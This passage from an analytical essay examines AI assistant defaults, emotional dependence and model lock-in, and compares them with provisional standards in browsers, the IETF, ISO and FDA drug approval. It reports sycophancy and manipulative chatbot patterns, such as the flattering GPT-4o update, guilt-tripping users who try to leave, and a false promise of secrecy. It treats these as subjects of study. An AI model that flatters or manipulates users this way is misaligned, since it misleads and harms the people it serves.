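*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* uses the trial to argue that emotional support from AI is path-dependent. People try an assistant for ordinary purposes, find it unexpectedly comforting and return to it, so an accidental first experience shapes where they look for comfort later. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports this idea better than the OpenAI study does. People who used a warm model for a month were more interested in future AI companionship than people who used a cold one, while a single session made no difference a month later.

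*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games every day for three weeks. It found that chatting with Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. In the month after the trial, 62% of the word-game group kept playing but only 22% of the Replika group kept chatting.

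But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, several times the typical effect of giving up social media. It also gave a companion to people it had recruited, whereas those at risk are probably people who seek one out.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had made that choice, all users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up heavier use, treated the chatbot more as a companion or confided in it more had lower well-being at the second survey, after allowing for their well-being at the first. The study cannot show that the app lowered anyone's well-being, because unhappy people may be more likely to continue and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer again. These findings do not contradict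 the Replika trial, because a companion could have little effect on an average person in three weeks and still harm some committed users over a year.

Nearly all of these studies tested models that companies have since replaced. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Their findings about agreement should carry over to newer models that agree as much, but nobody can assume that a particular new model does.

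### Two weeks without an assistant

In the most recent large trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent on other devices.

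The 14-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. They saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and working hours did not clearly change. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. About 84% of the participants had used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, so losing an artificial friend is unlikely to explain the result.

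Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical questions used to bring people together. In written answers, some participants described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues, but only 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life. People who had used ChatGPT for longer became less lonely than newer users did, and daily time on it made no difference.

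The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the size of the one they found, and small effects that are barely statistically significant are often overestimates. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%). A statistical correction for the dropouts gave similar results, but it relies on assumptions about why people left. Participants also knew which group they were in, and all of them had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which the people who depend on it most might have refused.

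Despite these weaknesses, the trial gives researchers reason to look for effects in ordinary use as well as in companionship. Most concern about chatbots, including the EU's proposed rules for minors, centres on simulated relationships, but limiting an assistant's warmth will not solve the problem if people become lonelier because it is useful.

### Observed and possible patterns

Joshi and colleagues collected the manipulative designs, or "dark patterns", that researchers had identified in earlier technologies, and found 37 that could apply to chatbots. The list includes behaviours that anyone can see in current products and others that are only possible. The table sorts some of them by the strength of the evidence, which includes the experiments described above.

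| Evidence | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Experiments have measured an effect on users | Sycophancy, simulated feelings, guilt when users try to leave |
| The report gives examples from real products | Saving chats and training on them by default, false promises of secrecy, closing teasers, rewards for logging in on consecutive days |
| The report describes a possibility | Deliberately unpredictable rewards, persuasion tailored to one user's history, confusing price tiers, purchases without clear consent |
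| The report states that it has no evidence of the pattern so far | Exploiting moments of emotional vulnerability, charging users to avoid losing something they already have |

For several patterns, the evidence is one conversation that the researchers had with a chatbot, which shows that a behaviour occurs but not how often. They warn that the same prompt may produce a different answer another time. When they asked Meta AI to keep a secret, it promised to do so, although Meta can use the chat. That promise is clearly misleading, even if it was made only once. But the report also classes ChatGPT's and Claude's questions about room dimensions as a way of extracting personal data, and most people asking for furniture advice would probably welcome those questions.

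The list is more useful for deciding what to watch than for measuring current harm. The patterns that have not been observed are in some ways the most useful entries, because companies have not yet built products or revenue around them. For example, charging people to keep an AI companion's memories would be much easier to prevent now than after many companies depended on the income.

### What the assistant replaces

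This research is often criticized for comparing chatbots with the wrong alternative. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise. In an experiment he describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. A chatbot therefore looks helpful if the alternative is watching videos, but makes little difference if the alternative is talking to a stranger. The experiment did not compare the chatbot with spending an evening with friends.

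Tappin applies the argument to the study in *Science*. The study's human comparison came from Reddit users and advice columnists, who have no reason to spare anyone's feelings. In one experiment, the researchers had instructed the less agreeable model to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Most people would take a quarrel to a friend or partner, who might side with them more readily than the Reddit users, the columnists or that model would.

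The reported results imply that willingness to make amends averaged about 4.9 out of 7 after people talked to the critical model and 4.4 after they talked to the agreeable one. The experiment did not include conversations with friends, so we can't tell from it whether the agreeable model made people more or less willing to apologise than a friend would have. If talking to a friend would have left them at 4.2, the agreeable model made them slightly more willing, but if it would have left them at 4.7, the model made them less willing.

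This objection is strong against calling AI advice harmful overall, but much weaker against using the study to choose a default. A company deciding how agreeable to make its assistant will release it either way, so it needs to know how one version compares with another. The study's weakness for that purpose is that its comparison model condemns users, and no company would release such a model. The neutral model that Ibrahim and colleagues built is a more realistic alternative, and the harm they found was small.

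An assistant's default style can also affect how much human conversation it replaces. In their three-week trial, people with the agreeable model came closer to being as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. A more agreeable assistant could therefore replace more conversations, including some with friends who would have disagreed. Measuring that would take a trial that varied the assistant's style, included a group without AI and recorded whom people asked for advice. Tappin adds that the alternatives will also change as more people use AI, since the friend someone would have called may be busy with a chatbot too. So, as with Felton's argument about social media, trials in which individuals give up AI one at a time could miss part of the effect.

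## What makes AI defaults hard or easy to change

An AI company can change its assistant for every user at once, because the model runs on the company's own computers. Companies also replace models often. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 and left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original. Netflix, by comparison, has had autoplay on by default since 2012.

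Some of an assistant's habits disappear within about a year, when a new model replaces the old one. Others pass to the next model and can stay locked in for longer.

### An update withdrawn within days

The best evidence that AI defaults can be easy to change is OpenAI's reversal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

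The cause was how OpenAI scored the model's answers during training. The scores combine several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, a small group of users liked the new version in an A/B test, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It relied on the users' reaction. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

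By Collingridge's criteria, this mistake was easy to correct because the company discovered it within days and still had the old version. However, the flattery was extreme enough for people to notice, and they had no time to get used to it. A milder change that users enjoyed could have passed the same checks and stayed. The rollback also reduced sycophancy only to its earlier level. Fortune (2025) reported experts' view that a full solution would need bigger changes to how companies develop and train models.

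### Users who become attached

Changing an assistant is harder once people have used it for months. In an early example, the maker of the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in 2023. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes research in which users experienced the change as their companion's death. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a Harvard study in which Replika users were more satisfied with their relationship with the app than with their close friendships. Within weeks, the company grandfathered people who had joined before February 2023 by letting them return to the earlier version, so only newer users had to accept the change.

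OpenAI met a similar reaction on 7 August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. Many people also objected to having no choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters cared about but not how many users agreed with them.

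OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly over the newer model's colder personality, but the company went ahead. The earlier protests had therefore delayed the change by about six months. They also affected later models. OpenAI (2026) said that users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

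*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that users' emotional attachment to a model makes later safety updates politically or commercially difficult. OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive conversation, even if the user had chosen a different one. According to Wu, this became another of the protesters' grievances. A company that tries to make an assistant safer may therefore face the most resistance from the users it is worried about.

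Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, object that companies and regulators treat these users as confused without showing that they are. Many know what they are talking to, and the company itself drew them into long conversations before withdrawing the model. This is a fair criticism of how some people dismissed the protests. Attachment makes change harder whether or not it is a mistake, but the objection affects how a company should respond. Users' loss is a reason to keep the old style if it was good for them, and to change it gradually and with warning if it harmed them.

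### Ratings from people used to the current style

Companies train new models partly on the preferences of people who already use the old ones. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that the usual methods rely on preferences collected at one moment, which do not update when people change. If existing users prefer what they are used to, training will tend to favor the familiar style, even if newcomers would like a different one just as much.

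The evidence for this is mixed. Keeman and Keeman tested the complaint that OpenAI's newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times with each of three models, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, and had an AI system score all 2,100 answers. Average empathy was 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis (9.20 for GPT-5-mini against 8.41 for GPT-4o) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

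So users may have missed a familiar manner more than empathy itself. But the scores were close to the top of the scale, where differences are hard to detect. GPT-5-mini was also the smallest model of its generation. And scoring might not capture changes in tone or rhythm that regular users notice at once.

In the A/B test of the April 2025 update, users liked a new version that flattered them more, so people evidently do not always prefer what they are used to. A company could measure the effect of familiarity by showing the same pairs of unlabelled answers to new and long-standing users. If the long-standing users chose the current style much more often than the new users did, the company could give their ratings less weight.

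### Habits that pass through training data

OpenAI trains its models partly on example answers written by earlier models, so a new model can repeat an old one's quirks. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless case. The word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often after GPT-5.1 came out. Goblins and other creatures kept appearing in metaphors, and staff noticed even more of them with GPT-5.4.

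Most mentions of goblins came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times the rate in all other answers. During training, a score meant to encourage the nerdy style unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned creatures. The habit then spread to answers given without that personality. Some of those answers probably went back into the training data, since OpenAI later found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5.

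OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the score and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

Staff could investigate this habit because "goblin" is an easy word to count. A slight tendency to agree, or to end with an offer of more help, could spread the same way and be much harder to trace.

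Laboratory experiments suggest that repeated copying also reduces variety. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), researchers trained each generation of a model on the previous one's text. With no new human text, coverage of rare words fell to 4% of its starting value by the sixth generation. When 30% of the training text was new human text, coverage still fell but levelled off at 41%.

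*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which models that adopted their own narrowed output as the standard never recovered what they had lost, whatever real data they received afterwards. The experiments dealt with words and knowledge, so they only suggest what might happen to conversational style. But they give companies a reason not to judge a new model by how closely it resembles the last one.

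### Copying from rivals

Developers also train models on other companies' outputs. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained Alpaca, a small chatbot, on about 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested models that imitated ChatGPT in this way. People rated the imitations about as highly as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that the imitations had learned its style and were much less accurate.

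Style seems to be easiest to copy, so one company's default could spread to models it does not control. If that company later changed its assistant, the copies would keep the old behaviour. Nobody outside the companies knows how common this is in commercial models, because developers rarely publish their training data.

### Software built on a particular version

Businesses build programs around how a particular model answers, so an update can break those programs. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses. OpenAI also gives workplaces temporary access to some older models while they adapt, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

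This dependence is a weaker obstacle to changing a default than attachment, because a company can keep the old version for the customers who need it and give everyone else the new one. Maintaining both costs the company money, but ordinary users do not have to wait for the change.

### A simulation of users and assistants

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of another way people and assistants could keep each other from changing. It simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant that keeps its own estimate of what its user values. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values, and another list represents the values that would suit current social conditions, which change over time.

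At each step, people move towards the values that suit current conditions, towards their neighbours' values and towards the assistant's estimate of them. The assistant updates its estimate towards the user's present values. Leaving out the neighbours and some small random changes, the rules are

- change in the user's values: *w*(*E* − *V*) + *a*(*M* − *V*)
- change in the assistant's estimate: *l*(*V* − *M*)

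Here *V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the assistant's estimate of them, and *E* for the values that suit current conditions. The user learns from the world at rate *w*, the assistant influences the user with strength *a*, and the assistant learns about the user at rate *l*.

Because the estimate averages past behaviour, it is always slightly out of date, and the assistant pulls its user back towards it. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the user ends up behind them by

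(*v*/*w*) × (1 + *a*/*l*)

The lag therefore depends on how strong the assistant's influence is compared with its speed of learning. The table uses the paper's default settings for the other parameters (*v* = 0.002 and *w* = 0.05).

| Influence (*a*) | Assistant's learning speed (*l*) | User's lag | Chance of using the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 99.8% |
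| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | over 99.9% |

The last column shows what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. In the model, people use the assistant as long as its estimate matches their values, whether or not those values still suit the world. In the third row, the user has fallen six times as far behind as someone whose assistant has no influence, and still uses the assistant just as much. Sycophancy makes the trap worse because it hides any mismatch that might have led the user to stop using the assistant.

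The paper describes a loop in which trust increases use and use increases influence. Its simulations include only part of this loop, because influence stays fixed as use grows. In them, more use only means that the assistant handles more tasks using its outdated estimate. A simulation of the full loop might produce a stronger effect.

People stay close to their old preferences in the model when

- conditions keep changing, or have recently changed suddenly
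- the assistant has a strong influence but learns slowly (after a sudden change, recovery took much longer with *a* above 0.25 and *l* below 0.1)
- people learn little from their own experience of the world

In one run, a group with an influence of 0.1 soon recovered from a large change, while a group with an influence of 0.5 was still far behind when the simulation ended, 120 steps after the change. The paper describes the second group as trapped, but by the equations above, a user always catches up eventually if conditions stop changing, so lock-in in this basic model is mostly a long delay. At the default settings, the remaining distance would eventually halve about every 32 steps with an influence of 0.1, and about every 89 steps with 0.5.

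In an extended version, social conditions themselves move towards what people currently value, so assistants that slow down their users slow down the whole society, including its institutions. This version is closer to how interaction norms work, since people's expectations of assistants depend largely on what they are used to.

### What the simulation can and cannot show

The simulation shows that a delay can arise even if the company doesn't want to hold anyone back and the assistant does exactly what its user wants. It also identifies what researchers would need to measure, above all how strongly assistants influence their users compared with how quickly the assistants notice that users have changed.

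The model can't show that any of this is happening. Tomašev and colleagues did not fit their numbers to data about real people, and a step does not correspond to a day or a month, so 89 steps could be a short time or a generation. They also assume that everyone has an assistant with the same settings. Most importantly, they assume that people are better off when they keep up with social change. They acknowledge that if a society were moving towards something harmful, such as weaker human rights, the same delay could protect people.

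As a remedy, they propose that an assistant reduce its influence and update its estimate faster when its user falls behind. A real assistant would have to infer this from indirect signs, and might mistake a settled conviction for an outdated one.

### Why present use is weak evidence

A company deciding whether to keep a default can look at how much people use it, but they use it partly because it is the default. OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then GPT-5.2 was the default, and Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported that only paying subscribers could choose a model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. That is still a small minority, but some of the other subscribers may have liked GPT-4o and never opened the menu.

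The same caution applies to the protesters, because GPT-4o had been the default for over a year and people who had spent that long with another model might have become attached to that one. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold models also suggests that a default can create some of the demand that later seems to justify it.

An experiment that let people try each version before choosing, like the one suggested for social feeds, would give better evidence. It still would not settle whether a popular style is good for them, as the studies of sycophancy show.

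### New models with old habits

Replacing a model may not change a norm, because norms depend on what people expect and what companies aim for. ChatGPT has used many models since 2022, and all of them have answered in an open-ended chat and in the first person.

Expectations also depend on the role an assistant fills. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's loneliness, which would seem reasonable from a maths tutor but wrong from a mental health service. Someone who has confided in GPT-4o for a year will probably judge its successor as a confidant, even if the company describes the new model as a tool for work.

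Studies comparing many models find that some traits change over time and others do not. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 records of AI agents at work, covering 80 models. They identified six stable traits, five of which varied with release date. Newer models stated their plans more often (a correlation of 0.42 with release date). They less often wrote as though working alongside the user, with words such as "we" and "please" (−0.68), and less often narrated their work with enthusiasm (−0.53).

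This is good evidence that an assistant's style can change. The researchers say the likely cause is training for independent work, which favours terse writing. But the agents were mostly doing tasks such as programming, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversation. In the models that Kirk and colleagues tested, relationship-seeking behaviour increased between 2023 and 2025.

Sycophancy seems more stable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 opening messages, in which a user leaned towards one side of a decision, and counted the arguments for and against that side in each reply. The researchers found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, and measures of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either. So sycophancy does not appear to have grown from one generation to the next, but companies' efforts after April 2025 did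 not produce a clear decline either. The study counted only first replies, so it would miss a model that gives way after the user insists.

Neither study follows one company's assistant from one model to the next, which would be the best test of whether habits carry over. Researchers could run the same conversations through every version and see which habits persisted, but they would need access to the old versions. On 17 February 2026, four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's later GPT-4o. When Wu wrote, the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o still available dated from November 2024. Outside researchers can therefore no longer test the GPT-4o that people had been protesting to keep.

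## Provisional standards

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 21 months after releasing it. The makers of a provisional standard are supposed to warn people much earlier. They adopt the standard on incomplete evidence and attach a status or process that marks it as open to change. Engineers, drug regulators and governments have all used provisional standards, and people have often come to depend on them anyway.

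### How web experiments became permanent

Web designers use the CSS language to control how pages look. Browser makers used to release unfinished CSS features under names that began with a code for the browser's engine, the software that displays pages. The code was "-webkit-" for WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari and at that time Google's Chrome, and "-o-" for Opera. The group that writes the CSS standard recommended these vendor prefixes for any feature still under discussion, as Opera explained in 2012. Once the standard was ready, sites were supposed to switch to the name without the prefix.

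According to the browser engineer Alex Russell, quoted in CSS-Tricks, people expected this to work because the names were ugly and web developers disliked proprietary code, so sites would drop the prefixes when they could. Instead, developers used prefixed features as soon as they appeared, and automated tools that added the prefixes made this easier.

Many mobile sites used only the WebKit version because some developers forgot the other prefixes and some assumed that every phone was an iPhone. People using Opera or Firefox missed effects their browsers could have displayed. In one of Opera's examples, white text disappeared because the page drew its dark background only in WebKit browsers.

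Opera studied the style sheets of the 10,000 most popular websites and in 2012 began testing a browser that supported 13 of its rival's prefixed features. It hoped to drop them later. According to Meyer's *The Vendor Prefix Predicament*, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had announced similar plans. Firefox adopted a set of the prefixes in September 2016 because sites looked broken without them (Taylor, 2016). The prefixes are now part of an official standard, WHATWG's *Compatibility*, which Apple, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft maintain together. It requires browsers to support more than 50 properties under their "-webkit-" names.

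The Mozilla developer Henri Sivonen argued in *Vendor Prefixes Are Hurting the Web* that some developers will always write for one engine if they can. Russell (2011) replied in *Vendor Prefixes Are A Rousing Success* that critics counted the harm and ignored how much prefixes had sped up work on CSS. Both were probably right. Prefixes let developers try features years before the standard was ready, but nothing limited how many sites could use them or for how long.

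### Origin trials

In 2013 Google split Chrome's engine from WebKit and said it would stop adding prefixes, but it still needed a way to test features on real websites. Jacob Rossi of Microsoft led a discussion of the problem at a standards meeting in about 2014, and Chrome's engineers later turned the ideas into origin trials. Rick Byers and Johnny Stenback, who work on Chrome, describe this history in *Eric and Brian talk to Google's Johnny Stenback and Rick Byers*, a podcast from Igalia, which develops browser software.

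A trial works as follows:

1. A developer registers a website for a trial and accepts that the feature is experimental and will not always be available.
2. Google issues a token, a short piece of code that the developer adds to the site's pages.
3. When someone visits such a page, Chrome checks the token and turns the feature on for that page.
4. Tokens expire, and the trial itself usually lasts no more than six Chrome releases, or about 24 weeks. To extend it, the feature's developers have to show substantial progress towards a launch, according to Chromium's *Running an Origin Trial*.

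Chrome also caps use. According to Google's *Origin Trials Guide for Web Developers*, Chrome turns a feature off everywhere if it appears in more than 0.5% of all Chrome page loads. Chrome tolerates brief spikes above the cap. All participating sites share it, so a site with 2% of page loads could use the feature on at most a quarter of them, even if no other site took part. If ten smaller sites each had 0.06% of page loads and used the feature on every page, together they would reach 0.6% and all ten would lose it.

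Google set the cap at 0.5% because it is willing to consider removing any feature used on fewer pages than that. The cap therefore keeps each experiment small enough to end. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a similar limit would stop any one design from gaining the lead that makes newcomers give up their own preference.

Byers estimated from his email that Chrome had run about 450 trials. Neither he nor Stenback knew of one that had forced Chrome to keep a feature it wanted to change. This is good evidence that the trials avoid the problem with prefixes, though it comes from people who help run them. Nobody seems to have published how many tested features launched, failed or spread to other browsers.

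Chrome has not applied the cap equally to every trial. Its approvers planned to let three advertising and privacy trials reach as much as 20% of page loads, because small samples could not show whether the technology worked. One risk Chromium listed was that developers might come to rely on a feature and press Chrome to keep it. To prevent this, Chrome planned to run each version for only two releases and change the next one enough that partners would have to rewrite their code. One of the three features, FLoC, grouped people by browsing habits so that advertisers could target them. Google abandoned it in 2022, so at least that trial did not make its feature permanent.

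Chrome has loosened another safeguard. Originally, a feature had to be unavailable between the end of its trial and its launch, so that no site could treat the trial as an early release. Features with strong evidence of demand can now skip this gap.

A cap in one browser also does not apply to others. Samsung turned on WebVR, a virtual reality feature, for everyone using its browser while Chrome was still testing it. Chrome avoided a conflict partly by luck, because WebVR's designers had replaced it with a new feature under a different name.

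### The evidence from a trial

Origin trials have been better at limiting use than at producing evidence. Google once required participants to give feedback, but Stenback doesn't think it ever removed anyone for not doing so. The feedback was seldom useful, and it has been optional since February 2024. Byers learns more from the number of sites that join. If nobody uses a feature during its trial, he takes that as a sign that it is not ready.

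The Prompt API, which lets websites use an AI model that runs on the visitor's own computer, was a harder test. Its trial began in August 2025. Outside reviewers suggested changing some of the names developers use to call the model, and Google changed them in February 2026. Changing them after a full launch would have been much harder. On 1 April 2026, Google asked Chrome's approvers for permission to release the feature to all sites (Bogadi, *Intent to Ship*, 2026).

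Google described developers' reaction as strongly positive. Ott, a critic of the decision, points out that an online page for developers to register interest had received two responses in seven months, and that the satisfaction scores came from Google's own survey of trial participants. Other browser makers opposed the launch, but Chrome's approvers allowed it. Byers, one of those approvers, later said he had been wrong to accept a vague statement about support from partners.

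The trial kept the feature easy to change, but the same company ran it, collected the evidence and made the decision. Byers has since asked for more specific evidence before approving launches. He also considered giving tokens only to companies willing to say publicly that they used a feature, which would let outsiders check with them.

Chrome also uses tokens to remove old features. XSLT is a language that some government and school websites use to display data. Chrome planned to turn it off by default in November 2026, but sites that registered could keep it until August 2027. These removal trials have no cap, and Google has extended some of them for many years. An end date is much easier to enforce before people depend on something.

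### Drafts and maturity levels

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical rules for the internet, has long marked documents as unfinished. Anyone can submit a proposal as an Internet-Draft, which has no official standing and expires after six months unless its authors post a new version. The IETF is now revising its own procedures through such a draft, *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), which expires on 25 December 2026 unless updated.

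The provisional stage for approved documents has been less successful. Under rules from 1996, a new specification began as a Proposed Standard, became a Draft Standard after separate teams had built working versions of it, and became a full Standard after wide use. Engineers were meant to use this experience to correct the specification or remove unused parts. The IETF also required yearly reviews of specifications that had gone two years without becoming full Standards.

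*Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) reported that the vast majority of specifications stayed at the first level and that the reviews had not taken place. The IETF merged the upper two levels and dropped the reviews. *Characterization of Proposed Standards* (Kolkman et al., 2014) reported that most popular IETF protocols were still Proposed Standards, which means that much of the internet runs on rules that are officially at the entry level.

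Housley and colleagues saw no ill effects from the missing reviews. This is weak evidence that the reviews would have found nothing, since nobody had done them. But that conclusion is plausible, because when two programs cannot exchange data, engineers usually notice and fix the problem without a review. The IETF had also begun to examine proposals more closely before approving them. Neither safeguard would help much with a design that mainly affected people's sleep or friendships, since nobody would notice a failure when it happened.

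The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets firmer time limits. It can publish a Publicly Available Specification quickly to meet an urgent need, but must turn it into a full standard or withdraw it within six years, according to ISO. It reviews International Workshop Agreements after three years, and these also have a six-year limit.

One such specification covered the safety of driver-assistance systems that can cause accidents without anything breaking, for example when a sensor misreads the road. ISO published it in 2019 and replaced it with a full standard in 2022. In December 2024 it published another, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, which will reach its time limit in 2030. ISO can make a committee decide by then, but the committee may still lack evidence about accidents. Withdrawing a document also doesn't change cars already built to it.

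### Makena

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant a provisional approval, called accelerated approval, to a drug for a serious condition if early evidence makes a benefit reasonably likely. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection for women who had previously given birth too early. The main study enrolled 463 women. About 37% of those given the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The FDA took the drop in early births as a likely sign that babies would be healthier. The company had already begun a larger trial to test whether they were.

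That trial took about nine years. Once doctors could prescribe the drug and professional guidelines recommended the hormone, few American women wanted to risk receiving a placebo, so the company recruited most participants abroad, mainly in Russia and Ukraine. In the results, published in 2019 and covering about 1,700 women, 11% of those given Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given a placebo. The babies' health did not clearly differ between the groups either.

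Makena stayed on sale for four more years. In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawing it. The agency proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The company argued that the women in the trial were at lower risk than the American patients who used the drug, and some doctors did not want to lose the only approved treatment. A second group of advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA ordered it in April 2023.

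The company's argument about risk was reasonable, because women in the placebo group gave birth early much less often in the second trial than in the first. But approval had helped create that problem by making American women hard to recruit. Once a software default spreads, it can hamper researchers in a similar way.

Makena was an unusually slow case, but other confirmatory trials were late too. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992 still had unfinished trials, and about a third of the 104 had missed a planned completion date. Many of the other drugs had later received full approval, so the system often worked.

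In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report their progress every 180 days, and the FDA can withdraw drugs faster because a company now gets a meeting and a written appeal instead of a full hearing. Under these rules the FDA could probably have removed Makena sooner after the trial failed. Requiring an early trial would have changed little, since Makena's had started before approval. The reform does not limit how many patients can take a drug while the evidence is incomplete.

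### Three conditions for success

These cases differ in how many people could rely on the provisional version, whether anyone had to produce evidence about it, and what would happen if the evidence never came.

| Procedure | Limit on reliance | Duty to produce evidence | Consequence if none comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor prefixes | None | None | None |
| Chrome's origin trials | 0.5% of page loads, with exceptions | Weak, and mostly at launch | The feature is turned off |
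| IETF Proposed Standards | None | None in practice | None |
| ISO's six-year specifications | None | None in particular | Conversion or withdrawal |
| Makena, under the old rules | None within the approved use | A confirmatory trial | Possible withdrawal after a hearing |

Limiting reliance matters most early on, because it keeps the other two conditions workable. If only a small share of people have a feature, researchers can still compare them with everyone else, and withdrawing it causes little trouble. Makena's manufacturer had to produce evidence, but there was no such limit on the drug's use, and its wide use delayed the trial and made withdrawal harder.

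An automatic consequence also shifts the burden of acting to whoever wants an extension. When an origin trial ends, Chrome's developers have to ask for more time. An expiry date in legislation shifts the burden in the same way. By contrast, the FDA had to build a case for removing Makena after the drug's trial failed.

But ending a trial for lack of evidence can remove something useful, and patients had more to lose from losing a drug than web users do from losing an animation. Instead of removing a feature, a company that failed to produce evidence could have to turn it off by default and leave it available to people who choose it.

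The conditions also work less well when one organisation controls all three. Google sets the cap, judges the evidence and decides on launches, and it has made exceptions for its own projects. Some of those exceptions were reasonable, but outsiders had no power to refuse any of them.

### Behaviour documents from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have begun to publish documents describing how their assistants should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and had issued six dated versions by December 2025. Anyone can compare the old versions in a public archive. The spec covers, among other things, when an assistant should refuse, whose instructions take priority and how it should treat disagreement.

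OpenAI alone decides what to change, and no rule specifies what evidence it needs. It uses its own testing, user feedback and public incidents. In 2025 it also surveyed about 1,000 people in different countries and adopted some of their preferences. In October 2025 it added guidance against encouraging users to become isolated or emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. The change came seven months after OpenAI's trial with MIT, though the timing does not prove that the trial prompted it.

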